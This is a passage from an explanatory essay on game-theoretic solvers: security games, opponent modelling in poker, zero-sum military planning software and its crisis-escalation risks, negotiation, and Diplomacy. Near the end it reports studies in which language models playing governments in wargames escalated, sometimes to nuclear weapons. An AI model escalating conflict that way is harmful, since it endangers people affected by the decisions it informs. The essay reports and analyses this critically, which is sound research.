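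De Nittis and Trovò call MATCH the best algorithm until 2013. Rahman and colleagues note that it can beat quantal methods when the defender has the wrong behavioural parameters. A fitted model seems to need good data to do better than a simple limit on losses. MATCH still needs the attacker's payoffs, because it uses them to calculate how much the attacker loses from each mistake.

It is also unclear which model to fit. Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, list several, each with support from psychological experiments, and conclude that researchers have not agreed on which describes people best. Instead of choosing one, they trained a neural network to predict the defender's payoff directly from past games, using 5,000 examples per game, all with simulated attackers. Against attackers who followed prospect theory, the network's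 average error rose from 0.01 with four targets to about 0.25 with 128, on payoffs between −1 and 1. Few security agencies have 5,000 recorded attacks, and neither simulated attackers nor experiment participants, who risk much less than a terrorist or a poacher, are a close substitute for real attackers.

### The price of a favourable tie

Most security solvers assume, as the patrol example does, that the follower breaks every tie in the leader's favour. This assumption defines the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which ARMOR uses. In the weak version, the follower breaks ties against the leader. Ordóñez and colleagues chose the strong version partly because, unlike the weak one, it always exists.

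Rahman and colleagues measured how much worse a defender does under this assumption when attackers are fallible. In their game, a defender hides a decoy on one machine in a network and an attacker chooses a machine to attack. The payoffs come from published severity scores for eight real vulnerabilities. The researchers created four games by combining two network sizes, 8 and 16 machines, with two versions of the scoring system. In the larger network, most of the vulnerable systems have a copy, such as a backup server.

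The number that the solver reports for a Stackelberg strategy is the defender's payoff at the most favourable of the tied targets. Rahman and colleagues prove that, as λ grows, the payoff of the same strategy against a quantal attacker approaches the average over all the tied targets. If *T* is the set of ties and *D<sub>t</sub>* is the defender's payoff when the attacker chooses *t*, the solver overstates the strategy's value by

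Δ = max<sub>*t*∈*T*</sub> *D<sub>t</sub>* − (1/|*T*|) Σ<sub>*t*∈*T*</sub> *D<sub>t</sub>*.

In the patrol example, Δ is 2.6 − 1.2 = 1.4. Even an almost perfectly rational attacker causes the full shortfall, because any tendency to err, however small, makes an indifferent attacker choose evenly.

Ties are common in security games because optimisation tends to leave several targets equally attractive. In the 16-machine game with the newer scores, the solver's strategy left five machines tied. The predicted payoff was −76.92, and the defender got between −77.41 and −77.45 against quantal attackers. With the older scores, nine machines were tied and the payoffs differed much more. The predicted payoff was −63.1, but the defender got about −80.

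The researchers then tested a defender who optimises against a quantal attacker but assumes the wrong λ. They tried six assumed values and six true values in each of the four games, and the quantal strategy beat the Stackelberg strategy in all 144 combinations. In the 16-machine game with the newer scores, its advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.49 points and averaged 0.19. That is less than 1% of the defender's loss, and Rahman and colleagues call the absolute margins modest.

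The paper's much larger gains, from 46% to 175%, come from a separate test. The researchers varied the rewards, penalties and costs across 25 configurations and compared the two strategies' average payoffs. They rebuilt and rescaled the payoffs each time, and a percentage gain depends on where zero falls on the scale. If a loss falls from 77 to 76, the gain is about 1%, but if 75 is subtracted from both numbers, the same improvement becomes a 50% gain. The quantal strategy did better in every configuration, which is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but the percentages are a poor guide to how much a real defender would gain.

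In a more informative comparison, Rahman and colleagues ran the fixed strategy for λ = 2 against 18 simulated attackers, many of whom did not follow the quantal formula. It beat the Stackelberg strategy against 12, roughly tied against two and lost narrowly against four. Its largest win was 1.08 points, against an attacker who considered every nearly best target and chose the one worst for the defender. Its losses, of 0.12 to 0.24 points, came against attackers who put all or much of their probability on the single best target, as the Stackelberg solution assumes.

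A defender who is unsure of λ therefore seems to risk little by assuming the attacker is somewhat fallible. The best value to assume is less obvious. In the smaller network with the newer scores, the defender did worst against an attacker with λ = 0.5, who was neither perfectly rational nor choosing almost at random. Optimising for a range of λ values instead of a single one improved the average result by only 0.03 points in the larger network.

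All of these attackers were simulated and valued the machines exactly as in the model. The networks also came from the same eight vulnerabilities. The tests cover wrong assumptions about how the attacker chooses, but the quantal strategy could still fail if the attacker wants something that the severity scores do not measure.

### When the prediction is wrong

A strategy tuned to one opponent can lose heavily to another. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured this in limit Texas hold'em. They recorded about five million hands from each of seven poker programs, modelled each program and computed a best response to each model. They then played every response against all seven programs and an approximate equilibrium strategy.

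Each best response beat the program it was built to exploit, sometimes by a huge margin, but most did badly against the other programs. The program A60 was so weak that its own best response won 2.17 small bets per hand from it, yet all six responses built for other programs lost to A60.

Restricted Nash response builds doubt about the opponent model into the game. A random draw at the start of each hand determines whether the opponent must follow the model, which happens with probability *p*, or can play anything, including the most damaging reply. The player can't see the outcome of the draw, so it must use one strategy for both cases, and an ordinary equilibrium solver can find that strategy. At *p* = 0 the result is an equilibrium strategy, and at *p* = 1 it is a best response to the model.

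In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the opponent is modelled as always throwing rock. If *p* is below one third, the restricted Nash response is still to choose each throw equally often. If *p* is between one third and two thirds, the response is to throw paper two times in three and rock one time in three. This wins two thirds of a point per round if the model is right and loses at most one third if it is wrong. If *p* is above two thirds, the response is to always throw paper, which wins a full point per round if the model is right but can lose a full point if it is wrong.

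Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than a restricted Nash response. They also found that, in poker, giving up a little profit against the model could dramatically reduce exploitability. The table shows results for responses with an exploitability of about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. The averages are over all eight opponents, including the target.

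| Target program | Best response: against target | Best response: average | Restricted Nash: against target | Restricted Nash: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |

The equilibrium strategy averaged 56, about the same as the restricted responses, without using a model of any opponent. A model helps mainly when the player knows which opponent it is facing. Johanson and colleagues therefore built a player that switched between four restricted responses according to its results. It won more than the equilibrium strategy against two competition programs that it had no models of. A player that switched between four best responses did poorly against the same programs.

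*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) adapts the method to games too large to solve at once. The program looks a limited distance ahead and recomputes its response during play. Its safety guarantee holds only if it also keeps every part of the game it has already solved, so the calculation grows with each move and becomes impractical in long games.

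The same caution applies to quantal models. In *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*, Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020) tested strategies for Goofspiel, a card game of secret bids, in a version with almost 100 million possible sequences of play. They measured how much each strategy gained against a quantal opponent and how exploitable the strategy was, both relative to the value of the game.

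| Strategy | Gain against the quantal opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate equilibrium | 1.191 | 0.115 |
| Tuned to the quantal opponent | 2.357 | 4.045 |
| Tuned, with some worst-case responses in training | 2.412 | 3.849 |

Tuning doubled the gain but increased exploitability more than thirtyfold. Compared with the equilibrium strategy, the better of the tuned strategies earns 1.22 more if the model is right and loses 3.73 more against a worst-case opponent. If those are the only two possibilities, it is worth using only if the player is at least 75% confident that the model is right.

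The third strategy adapts restricted Nash response by replacing the fixed opponent with a quantal one. Milec and colleagues chose its mixture to maximise the gain, so it remained highly exploitable. A defender who cared more about safety could choose a different mixture. The researchers also prove that the second method can do worse than an equilibrium strategy even against the quantal opponent it was designed for. That method looks for a best response to the opponent's current behaviour and ignores how that behaviour would change if the player committed to something else.

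Assuming a worst-case opponent whenever the model fails may be too pessimistic. Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, argue that a player with a reasonably good model should prepare for opponents whose play is close to what it predicts. They show that if each predicted probability is off by less than δ, the player's payoff differs from the prediction by at most *MN*δ, where *M* is the largest payoff in absolute value and *N* is the number of actions. With payoffs of up to 10 and eight actions, errors below 0.01 change the payoff by at most 0.8.

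This bound applies when the opponent's behaviour stays close to the prediction even after the player responds to that prediction. A poker program that never adapts meets this condition. An attacker who watches the patrols may not, because changing the patrols also changes the attacker's choice, as when the attacker switched targets in the patrol example.

### Attackers who mislead the defender

Ganzfried and Sun also warn that an opponent may deliberately mislead the model. For example, a poker player can start very cautiously, wait for the other side to adjust, and then become aggressive.

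In the patrol example, such deception could increase the attacker's payoff. Suppose the defender doesn't know how much the attacker values A and learns it by trying different patrols and watching which target the attacker chooses. The true values are still 6 for A and 4 for B, so an honest attacker gets 2.4. An attacker who behaves as if A were worth 20 leads the defender to guard A with probability 0.83, then attacks B, which is now less protected, and gets 3.33.

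The defender's expected loss rises from 1.2 to 1.67, the same loss the maximin strategy would have guaranteed without any data. Deception therefore removes the benefit of learning but leaves the defender no worse off than the maximin guarantee.

An attacker who plans only one serious attack can do far more damage. By behaving as if A were worth only 2, the attacker persuades the defender to guard it with probability 0.33. The model then predicts an attack on B and a loss of 0.67. If the attacker strikes A instead, the expected loss is 6.67, ten times the prediction. More data from the period of deception would not have corrected the model, because every observation fitted it.

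To mislead the defender into thinking it values A at 20, the attacker has to keep attacking A even when B is the better target. A single well-organised group might accept that. Independent poachers probably wouldn't, because each would have to give up better targets for a benefit that all of them shared. Learning from past attacks is therefore safer in a park with many small-time poachers than at an airport facing one patient group.

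A defender can limit the damage by capping the worst-case loss of any patrol plan, regardless of the data. In this example, a cap of 2.6 would keep the probability of guarding A at 0.74 or higher. The defender could still use what it learns about the attacker within that limit, and it would lose no more than 2.6 on average, even if the history were false.

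## Military planning as a zero-sum game

A defender who doesn't trust any prediction of the attacker's behavior can use a maximin strategy, which doesn't require one. In 2026 the Pentagon asked companies for planning software built on this idea. According to the text of the request published by G2Xchange, a government-contracting site, the software should find approximate Nash equilibria of "large-scale, zero-sum, imperfect-information games" without needing prior assumptions about the enemy's tactics.

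A zero-sum model assumes that the two sides' goals are directly opposed, so anything that hurts one side helps the other just as much. This is nearly true of a dogfight but false in a crisis that both sides would rather settle without a war. In such a crisis, a solver that relies on this assumption can recommend striking first.

### Strategy Robot's contracts

Tuomas Sandholm, whose lab built Libratus and Pluribus, founded Strategy Robot in early 2018 to sell military applications of the lab's research. That August the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the US military adopt commercial technology, awarded the company $10 million to study how its algorithms could apply to military simulations, as Mönch's *Poker Robot Implementing Defense Innovation Unit Programme* reported. Card Player describes the award as a two-year contract with the US Army.

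According to Quartz, Sandholm ended a 2018 talk about Libratus with a slide that listed war gaming, force planning, and planning at every level from tactics to strategy as possible uses. Facebook, which helped fund Pluribus a year later, announced that the project's poker-specific code would not be used for defence work. Sandholm agreed that this code was useless outside poker, but thought the ideas behind it could be used elsewhere.

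From November 2018 the company worked on an Air Force planning problem for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer. A second contract, worth $2,699,987 and running from December 2020 to August 2022, paid it to extend that work to more general Air Force problems. HigherGov's *Computational Game Theory AI Solution with a Clear Air Force Stakeholder Need* reproduces a summary in which the company argued that most military settings are imperfect-information games, but that planners rely on simulations, tabletop exercises or "gut feel" and leave both sides' options "poorly explored". The contract ran to completion, but that is little evidence of how good the resulting plans were.

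In *The State of Representing and Solving Imperfect-Information Games*, a 2025 talk at Stanford, Sandholm said that people traditionally used game theory by solving small, stylised games and then applying the insights, with judgement, to a far more complicated world. Computers can now solve a game in full detail, or in "a large, faithful abstraction". According to his speaker biography for the talk, Strategy Robot's mission is to prove that game theory is useful "when applied directly", and the company has produced several successful defence products.

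Applying a solver's plan directly removes a safeguard. Someone who takes only an insight from a small model knows that the model is crude and can discard the insight where it doesn't fit. A planner who receives a finished plan from a huge, detailed model has less reason to look for the model's errors, even though it can represent radar and missiles in great detail and still be wrong about what the enemy wants.

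The company may also sell tools that do rely on assumptions about tactics. Craft's *Strategy Robot*, a brief company profile, lists "opponent exploitation AI" alongside software for generating plans and choosing forces. Exploiting an opponent usually means giving up some of the maximin guarantee.

### Opponents, planning aids and operations

How much harm a misspecified game can do depends on how the military uses the solver.

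The mildest use is as a training opponent. The Marine Corps is running a "Mindgame Tournament" from December 1, 2026 to April 1, 2027, in which service members, government civilians and contractors play online against an AI from Strategy Robot. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that the games involve drone swarms and carrier strike groups, and that a language model will help players review their decisions afterwards. According to the official announcement, the AI adapts as the game unfolds and is "not a scripted computer opponent".

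The U.S. Marine Corps' *Road to the Commandant's Cup Wargaming Tournament* describes Fight Club, the group through which Marine Corps University runs its online wargames, as an extracurricular activity. If the AI plays a peculiar enemy there, the players lose some time or learn a few bad habits. The tournament could also help improve the software, since hundreds of games against motivated officers may expose weaknesses that the developers missed.

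Wargames can influence real decisions. The Air Force has a wargaming system, WarMatrix, and Air Combat Command reported that one of its events gave the service's two top leaders insights into future concepts, capabilities and force design. A mistaken assumption in such a wargame could affect which aircraft the Air Force buys.

Planning aids are closer to the fighting. They propose courses of action, the military term for outline plans, and a commander chooses among them. The 2026 Pentagon call is for a planning aid, as is DISCORD, a two-year programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DISCORD will combine live sensor data, simulation and game theory to generate tactical options. Govly's *DARPA Solicitation for AI-Driven Tactical Decision Support (DISCORD Program)* (2026) explains that commanders should get a varied set of strategies instead of a single optimum, so that they can use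 their own judgement. If the game is misspecified, this variety helps only when the strategies rest on different assumptions about the enemy, rather than all being solutions to the same wrong game.

Older game-solving software for Marine wargames left more of the work to people. An advocate of one such system stressed in National Defense's *Marine Wargames Blending AI with Human Thinking* (2023) that the human still supplied the initial strategy.

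In July 2026, US Special Operations Command issued the request nearest to operational use, for software that computes game-theoretic plans for both sides and coordinates at least 200 drones despite jamming, enemy fire and bad weather. The developer must prepare for a demonstration more than 100 nautical miles offshore. According to Sweetspot's *Replanning for Evasive Autonomy to Counter Threats* (2026), the developer must also encode the commander's intent in a formal utility function, which turns that intent into payoffs.

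Commander's intent is normally a short statement of what an operation should achieve. An officer told to keep a strait open can decide on the spot how many drones to risk, or whether to fire on a boat that may be full of fishermen. Whoever writes a utility function has to settle such questions beforehand, and the software will give no weight to anything the function leaves out. This is still only a request for a prototype, and none of these programmes is evidence that any force has used an equilibrium solver to direct combat.

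### What the 2026 call assumes

The Pentagon call is topic OSW26BZ02-DV004 in a research programme for small businesses. Govly's *SBIR Solicitation* links it to the Strategic Capabilities Office, which reports to the Secretary's staff. The Pentagon released the topic on May 6, 2026 and accepted proposals until June 24. According to Sweetspot's *Game-Theoretic AI for Robust Course of Action (COA) Generation and Wargaming* (2026), bidders needed a mature prototype and measured results against expert human teams.

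The software must learn by self-play in a detailed simulator. It should run on ordinary workstations, have a usable plan ready whenever the user stops it, and scale from a single air fight to long campaigns with thousands of units on land, at sea and in the air. The plans must consist of parts that officers recognise from military doctrine, and commanders must be able to understand the reasons for them. The "paramount evaluation criterion" is whether the software can defeat experienced red teams, the people who play the enemy in an exercise.

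Avoiding assumptions about tactics is a sensible aim, since nobody has data on how an enemy will fight a future war. The Pentagon's request for zero-sum games also makes technical sense, because the solvers' guarantees are strongest for those games.

The demand for doctrinal building blocks could weaken those guarantees. Limiting Blue, the planner's own side, to familiar manoeuvres only lowers the guaranteed payoff. But if the developer also limits Red, the enemy, to doctrinal manoeuvres during self-play, the software's plans will account only for those manoeuvres. Such omissions made Waugh and colleagues' poker strategies highly exploitable. A developer could avoid this by restricting only Blue and allowing Red any action the simulator supports.

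The assumption about goals is harder to avoid, and its accuracy depends on the problem. Purush Iyer, who led research on adversarial reasoning at the Army Research Office, told Quartz that work like Sandholm's could help model dogfights or guide policy in confrontations such as the one over Iran's apparent sabotage of oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. He described the aim as "maximum punishment for the adversary" on a limited budget.

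Two pilots in a dogfight have almost nothing to gain from cooperating, and the same is true of opponents in many short tactical problems. For example, *Capture, Shield, or Neutralize* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, 2026) treats a chase as a zero-sum game. The software repeatedly solves the next short stretch of the chase, in which the evader either gets through or doesn't, so that the pursuers can anticipate the evader's path and block it.

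The governments in the Hormuz confrontation disagreed bitterly, but a wider war would have harmed both, and either could have brought it on by punishing the other as much as possible. A campaign that lasts for weeks gives both sides reasons to limit escalation, spare their own forces and leave room for a ceasefire. Because the call covers everything from single fights to extended campaigns, the same software would have to handle problems where the zero-sum assumption is nearly right and problems where it is badly wrong.

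### A crisis in which both sides could hold

Suppose Blue and Red must each choose whether to hold fire or strike, without knowing the other's choice. Each cell of the table lists Blue's payoff first.

| | Red holds | Red strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Blue holds | 2, 2 | −3, 1 |
| Blue strikes | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

Peace is the best outcome for both sides. Striking first has some value because it limits the damage the other side can do. The worst outcome is to hold and be struck.

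A zero-sum solver assumes that Red's payoffs are Blue's with the opposite sign. The Red in the model therefore gets 2 from mutual strikes and −2 from peace, the reverse of the true values. This Red always strikes, because striking lowers Blue's payoff whatever Blue does. Blue then gets −3 by holding and −2 by striking, so the solver recommends striking and reports a value of −2. Randomising doesn't help, because any probability of holding lowers Blue's expected payoff against a Red that strikes.

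In the true game, both sides holding is also an equilibrium. If Blue holds, Red gets 2 by holding and only 1 by striking. Suppose Blue thinks that Red will hold with probability *q*. Then Blue expects

2*q* − 3(1 − *q*) = 5*q* − 3 from holding, and

*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 2 from striking.

Holding is at least as good whenever *q* is one half or more.

| Probability that Red holds | Blue's payoff from holding | Blue's payoff from striking |
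|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2.0 | −1.4 |
| 50% | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The solver's guarantee is still correct because Blue's own payoffs are right, so striking gives Blue at least −2 whatever Red does. The error is in the assumption that Red will choose the action that is worst for Blue, which hides Blue's chance of getting 2.

Measuring exploitability wouldn't reveal the problem. Both sides striking is also an equilibrium of the true game, since neither can gain by holding alone. The computed strategies therefore have zero exploitability under both the zero-sum and the true payoffs, even though each side's payoff would be 4 higher if both held.

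Experience might not reveal the misspecification either. If Red learns that Blue plans with this solver, Red should expect a strike, and its best response is to strike as well. Red would then behave as the model predicted, and Blue's analysts could conclude that they had understood Red correctly. The same happens if Red buys a similar solver and enters its own payoffs.

A planner can also make the game zero-sum by scoring each side's result minus the other's, for example by comparing losses. Peace and mutual strikes then both score 0 for Blue, a lone strike by Blue scores 4, and a lone strike by Red scores −4. On this scale Blue does better by striking even if Red is certain to hold. The first model only added a pessimistic assumption about Red, but this one changes Blue's goal by counting a shared disaster as no worse than peace. The guarantee therefore no longer applies to what Blue cares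 about.

A Stackelberg solver with both sides' true payoffs would recommend the opposite, that Blue commit to holding. If Red can see and believe the commitment, Red's best response is also to hold, and Blue gets 2. This advice depends on knowing Red's payoffs, which Blue can easily get wrong.

### The case for the cautious answer

A planner could defend the recommendation to strike. Holding is better for Blue only if Red also holds, and intelligence about another government's intentions is often poor. Suppose a lone strike is worth 3 to Red instead of 1. Red then does better by striking whatever Blue does, and Blue gets −3 if it holds. Blue can't observe whether Red's payoff is 1 or 3, and a Red that is planning one surprise attack has good reason to look peaceful beforehand.

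The threshold of one half comes from payoffs chosen for simplicity. If Blue loses 6 instead of 3 when it is struck while holding, it should hold only if Red is at least 80% likely to hold too. A country whose forces could be destroyed on the ground in the first hour might reasonably demand even more confidence.

These points support preparing for an attack more than launching one. Suppose Blue can also disperse and protect its forces without threatening Red, for a payoff of 1.5 if Red holds and −1.8 if Red strikes. The zero-sum solver now recommends protecting the forces, because −1.8 is a better worst case than −2. If Red holds, Blue gets 1.5 instead of the 1 it would have got by striking. Worst-case planning therefore isn't inherently aggressive, and it led to a strike in the first version partly because the model included no good way to defend.

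This suggests a fairly easy precaution for users of zero-sum solvers, which is to add defensive and delaying options to the model before trusting a recommendation to attack. It won't help in every crisis, since some forces are hard to protect and some defensive measures look like preparations for war.

Planners can also place limited trust in Red by computing a restricted Nash response to a model in which Red holds. If Blue can only hold or strike, the response is to hold once *p*, the probability that Red follows the model, reaches one half. Planners must choose *p* openly, whereas a plain zero-sum solver in effect sets it to zero.

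### What beating a red team would test

Wins against skilled officers are useful but limited evidence that the software finds good plans under the simulator's rules. They can't show that a real enemy's goals are the opposite of Blue's, because the exercise's designers set the red team's goals in advance.

In an exercise based on the same crisis, a red team ordered to hurt Blue as much as possible would strike every time. Software that strikes would score −2 and a human planner who holds would score −3, so the software would win every game. Against a real Red that would have held, the human would have scored 2 and the software 1. The software would look better under the call's most important criterion because the exercise, like the software, wrongly assumes that Red wants to hurt Blue as much as possible.

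A better test would give the red team its own interests, including things it wants to avoid, and would score Blue on Blue's results alone. Both sides would also need ways to pause, signal and back down. George Mason University's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an exercise with some of these features. Fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives faced an AI playing Russia in an Arctic conflict. The AI had to weigh its strategic objectives against escalation risks and institutional pressures, and produce a single national decision each turn.

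That AI's goals were still the designers' guesses about Russia, so testers could run a plan against several Reds: one that wants to destroy Blue's forces, one that wants a limited gain and then a ceasefire, and one that mainly fears being attacked. If a plan does well only against the first, its users should know that before they adopt it.

### How many options planners explore

The main argument for these systems is that current planning is slow and considers too few options. By the call's estimate, planners examine only a "vanishingly small fraction" of the possible courses of action for either side. Thomas Lawhead, a senior Air Force strategy official, said that developing both sides of a wargame has generally taken six months to a year (Heckmann, 2026). AFWERX's *Wargaming and AI for All* (2023), a presentation from the Air Force's innovation arm, adds that planners get too few runs to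 compare courses of action statistically. Testing a change in the other side's strategy may require another game with more than a year of planning. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, manual refereeing and static maps also limit how often and how deeply staffs can test a plan.

Experiments partly support this complaint. In an Air Force test covered by Breaking Defense (2026), human planners took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, only 48% of which counted as viable and tactically valid. The officer in charge reported no hallucinations from the AI aids but cautioned against reading too much into the comparison with people. In other recent Air Force tests, planning algorithms made subtle errors. Breaking Defense doesn't describe the AI aids as equilibrium solvers, so the result is more informative about the room for improvement in human planning than about game theory.

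Analysts can also use large numbers of simulated runs to answer questions that they can't answer with a handful of human games. Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026) describes a German project that simulated about 5,000 fights between fleets of uncrewed vessels. How well a fleet's capabilities worked together mattered more than the number or quality of its individual vessels. Tactics from specialised AI agents usually beat tactics from language models.

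The argument is convincing for problems like these, where the two sides are already fighting and the simulator covers what matters. Software that checks millions of enemy replies will probably catch dangers that a tired staff would miss. But more search doesn't correct the payoffs. If the model gives no value to an enemy withdrawal that leaves both sides intact, the solver will never favor a plan for making such a withdrawal easier, however many plans it examines.

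Human wargames have similar faults, so they are an imperfect benchmark. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) notes that wargames give human players a strong and unrealistic bias towards action. It also reports that most of the self-described analytic wargames they reviewed, which are meant to work like scientific experiments, had too few control runs and didn't adequately measure statistical significance. A solver can at least replay a game thousands of times with one assumption changed. That may be its most valuable use in planning, and it doesn't require anyone to follow the strategy the solver computes.

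### Critics of AI wargaming

The Naval War College tried new simulation and AI tools in Global 21, a wargame with more than 700 participants that ran for nine 20-hour days. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, November 2026) reports that the AI tools could struggle to identify which player decisions mattered and to separate important developments from noise. The tools also needed more computers, specialists and space, which weakens the argument that automation will make wargaming cheap.

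Compton and colleagues warn that technology can begin to determine a game's design. If a simulation takes an hour to run, for instance, designers may be tempted to build the turns around that hour. Equilibrium solvers could create a similar temptation because they work best on two-player zero-sum games. An office that has paid for one may start to describe its problems that way, leaving out allies, neutral countries and negotiations because the software handles them poorly.

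Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever replace professionals in matrix wargames, in which players propose actions and argue about whether they would work. Cohen points out that people bring grudges, preferences and forgetfulness to a game, and these help it resemble real decision-making. Professional wargamers also tend to care more about how players reach decisions than about who wins.

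Much of this criticism doesn't apply to a maximin solver, which doesn't try to imitate a human enemy, but Cohen's question of how a computer understands victory does. Cohen argues that human players balance their side's interests against survival and a general need for stability. A zero-sum solver has no term for stability unless someone writes it into Blue's payoffs, and even then the model's Red will try to destroy it, because Red gains whatever Blue loses.

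The best-known evidence of AI systems escalating in wargames comes from language models, which generate text learned from examples. They are not equilibrium solvers and offer no guaranteed payoff. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models act as the governments of simulated nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in rare cases to nuclear weapons. In a 2026 study that League and Dawson cite, Kenneth Payne found that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of simulations.

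League and Dawson expected similar results when they had language models play two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. In the first version, the players chose their own aims and avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red, one of the two states, also had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again backed down, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the researchers gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

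This suggests that the objective may matter more than any aggressive tendency in the model. The evidence is thin, since League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their set-up also differed from Payne's in at least two ways: the players had no specified goals at first, and they could propose any move instead of choosing from a menu. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie have proposed a different explanation, that the models learned from texts with a lot of coercion and deterrence theory but little about de-escalation.

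Analysts can isolate the effect of the objective much more easily with an equilibrium solver. They can keep the moves and the simulator fixed, replace Red's payoffs with another plausible set, and solve the game again. In the crisis example, raising Red's payoff for a lone strike from 1 to 3 removes the equilibrium in which both sides hold. A planner who ran that comparison would learn that the decision to strike depends on a judgement about Red's aims, and could ask intelligence analysts about those aims before acting on the plan.

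## Negotiation and games with more than two players

Dropping the zero-sum assumption lets a solver find agreements that benefit both sides, such as holding fire in the crisis example, but it also removes the solver's guarantee. A negotiator who follows an equilibrium strategy may get nothing unless the other party follows the same equilibrium, as with the two drivers on the narrow road.

### Two reasonable demands that fail together

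Suppose Ann and Bob have to split 10. Each writes down a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing.

Demands of 6 for Ann and 4 for Bob are a Nash equilibrium, because either of them would get nothing by asking for more and would get less by asking for less. Demands of 5 and 5 are also an equilibrium, as is every other pair of positive demands that adds up to 10. If Ann's solver finds the first equilibrium and Bob's finds the second, both solvers would correctly report an exploitability of zero, but Ann would demand 6, Bob would demand 5, and both would get nothing.

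The maximin strategy helps little. No demand guarantees Ann anything, since Bob could demand all 10. If the rules allow only whole numbers from 1 to 9, her maximin strategy is to demand 1.

Ann and Bob can waste money even when they both play the same equilibrium. In one such equilibrium, each demands 6 a third of the time and 4 otherwise. Both demand 6 and get nothing one time in nine, and each averages only 4 overall.

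Negotiators can try to solve equilibrium selection, the problem of choosing among equilibria, by adopting the same rule. The best-known rule, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what each would have without a deal. If Ann and another party are dividing 10 units and neither gets anything without a deal, the product is *x*(10 − *x*), where *x* is Ann's share, and it is highest when *x* is 5.

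However, a shared rule works only if the parties also agree on the payoffs. Suppose Ann has another offer worth 2, which Bob doesn't know about. Her solver maximises (*x* − 2)(10 − *x*), so she demands 6, while Bob still demands 5. The talks fail, although both solvers applied the same rule correctly.

Ann can protect herself by asking for less. If she expects Bob to demand either 4 or 5, demanding 5 always gets her 5, while demanding 6 gets her 6 if Bob demands 4 and nothing if he demands 5. Demanding 5 is better if there is more than a one in six chance that Bob demands 5.

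### A wrong reservation price

A reservation price is the worst price a party would accept. Suppose a buyer values a good at 60 and believes the seller will accept any price of 40 or more. The buyer can make one final offer, in whole numbers. The solver offers 41, which leaves the seller slightly better off than refusing and should earn the buyer 19.

If the seller's true minimum is 45, the seller refuses, and the two parties lose a joint gain of 15 (60 minus 45).

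| Offer | Buyer's gain if the minimum is 40 | Buyer's gain if the minimum is 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 19 | 0 |
| 46 | 14 | 14 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 |

An offer of 50 earns the buyer 10 whichever belief is correct, and it would also succeed with any other minimum below 50. If the buyer is sure that the minimum is one of the two values, an offer of 46 is better than 50. It also beats 41 on average if the chance that the minimum is 45 exceeds 26%.

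An equal error in the other direction does less harm. If the true minimum were 35, the buyer would pay 5 more than necessary but still gain 19.

A zero-sum solver would be useless here because it would model a seller who refuses every price below 60 just to deny the buyer a gain. Every offer up to 60 would therefore appear worthless.

In longer talks, the buyer can raise the offer after a refusal. But a seller who would accept 41 as a final offer may refuse it at first, hoping for more, so a refusal doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong.

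### Diplomacy without human data

The best experimental evidence on clashing equilibria comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres. All players give their orders at the same time. An attack often needs support from another player's unit, and the supporting order must match the attack exactly. In the "no-press" version, the players can't send messages, so they can coordinate only through their moves.

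In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. On each turn, DORA picks a manageable set of moves from the more than 10<sup>20</sup> that may be available, computes an approximate equilibrium among them, and uses the result to improve its estimates of how good each position is.

DORA was superhuman at a two-player, zero-sum version of Diplomacy. It averaged 78% against top players over 26 games, after a correction for luck, although the players could practise against it first. But an adversary trained against a fixed copy of DORA won 90.5% of games, or 85.8% when DORA searched for extra moves during play. DORA was therefore still far from an equilibrium strategy, even in a game where such a strategy would have been safe against any opponent.

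In the seven-player version, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another. Scores depend on how many supply centres each player holds at the end, and seven equally good players would each average 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier agent that learned from human games. The "human-start agent" in the table began with networks trained on human games and improved through self-play.

| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's score |
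|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| DORA | Human-start agent | 2.2% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence of a clash. Both agents were trained by the same method with different random seeds, yet each did badly among copies of the other. If their strategies had been interchangeable, both would have scored about 14.3%. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the runs converged to different equilibria, perhaps with different conventions for who attacks and who supports.

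Having more than two players doesn't always cause this problem. Pluribus, which also learned by self-play without human data, beat professionals at six-player poker. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* suggests that this may be because poker offers few opportunities to cooperate. A poker player doesn't need anyone else to make a matching move, whereas an attack in Diplomacy can fail without one. A team considering a solver for a new problem should therefore ask how many parties are involved and how much the results depend on coordinating with them.

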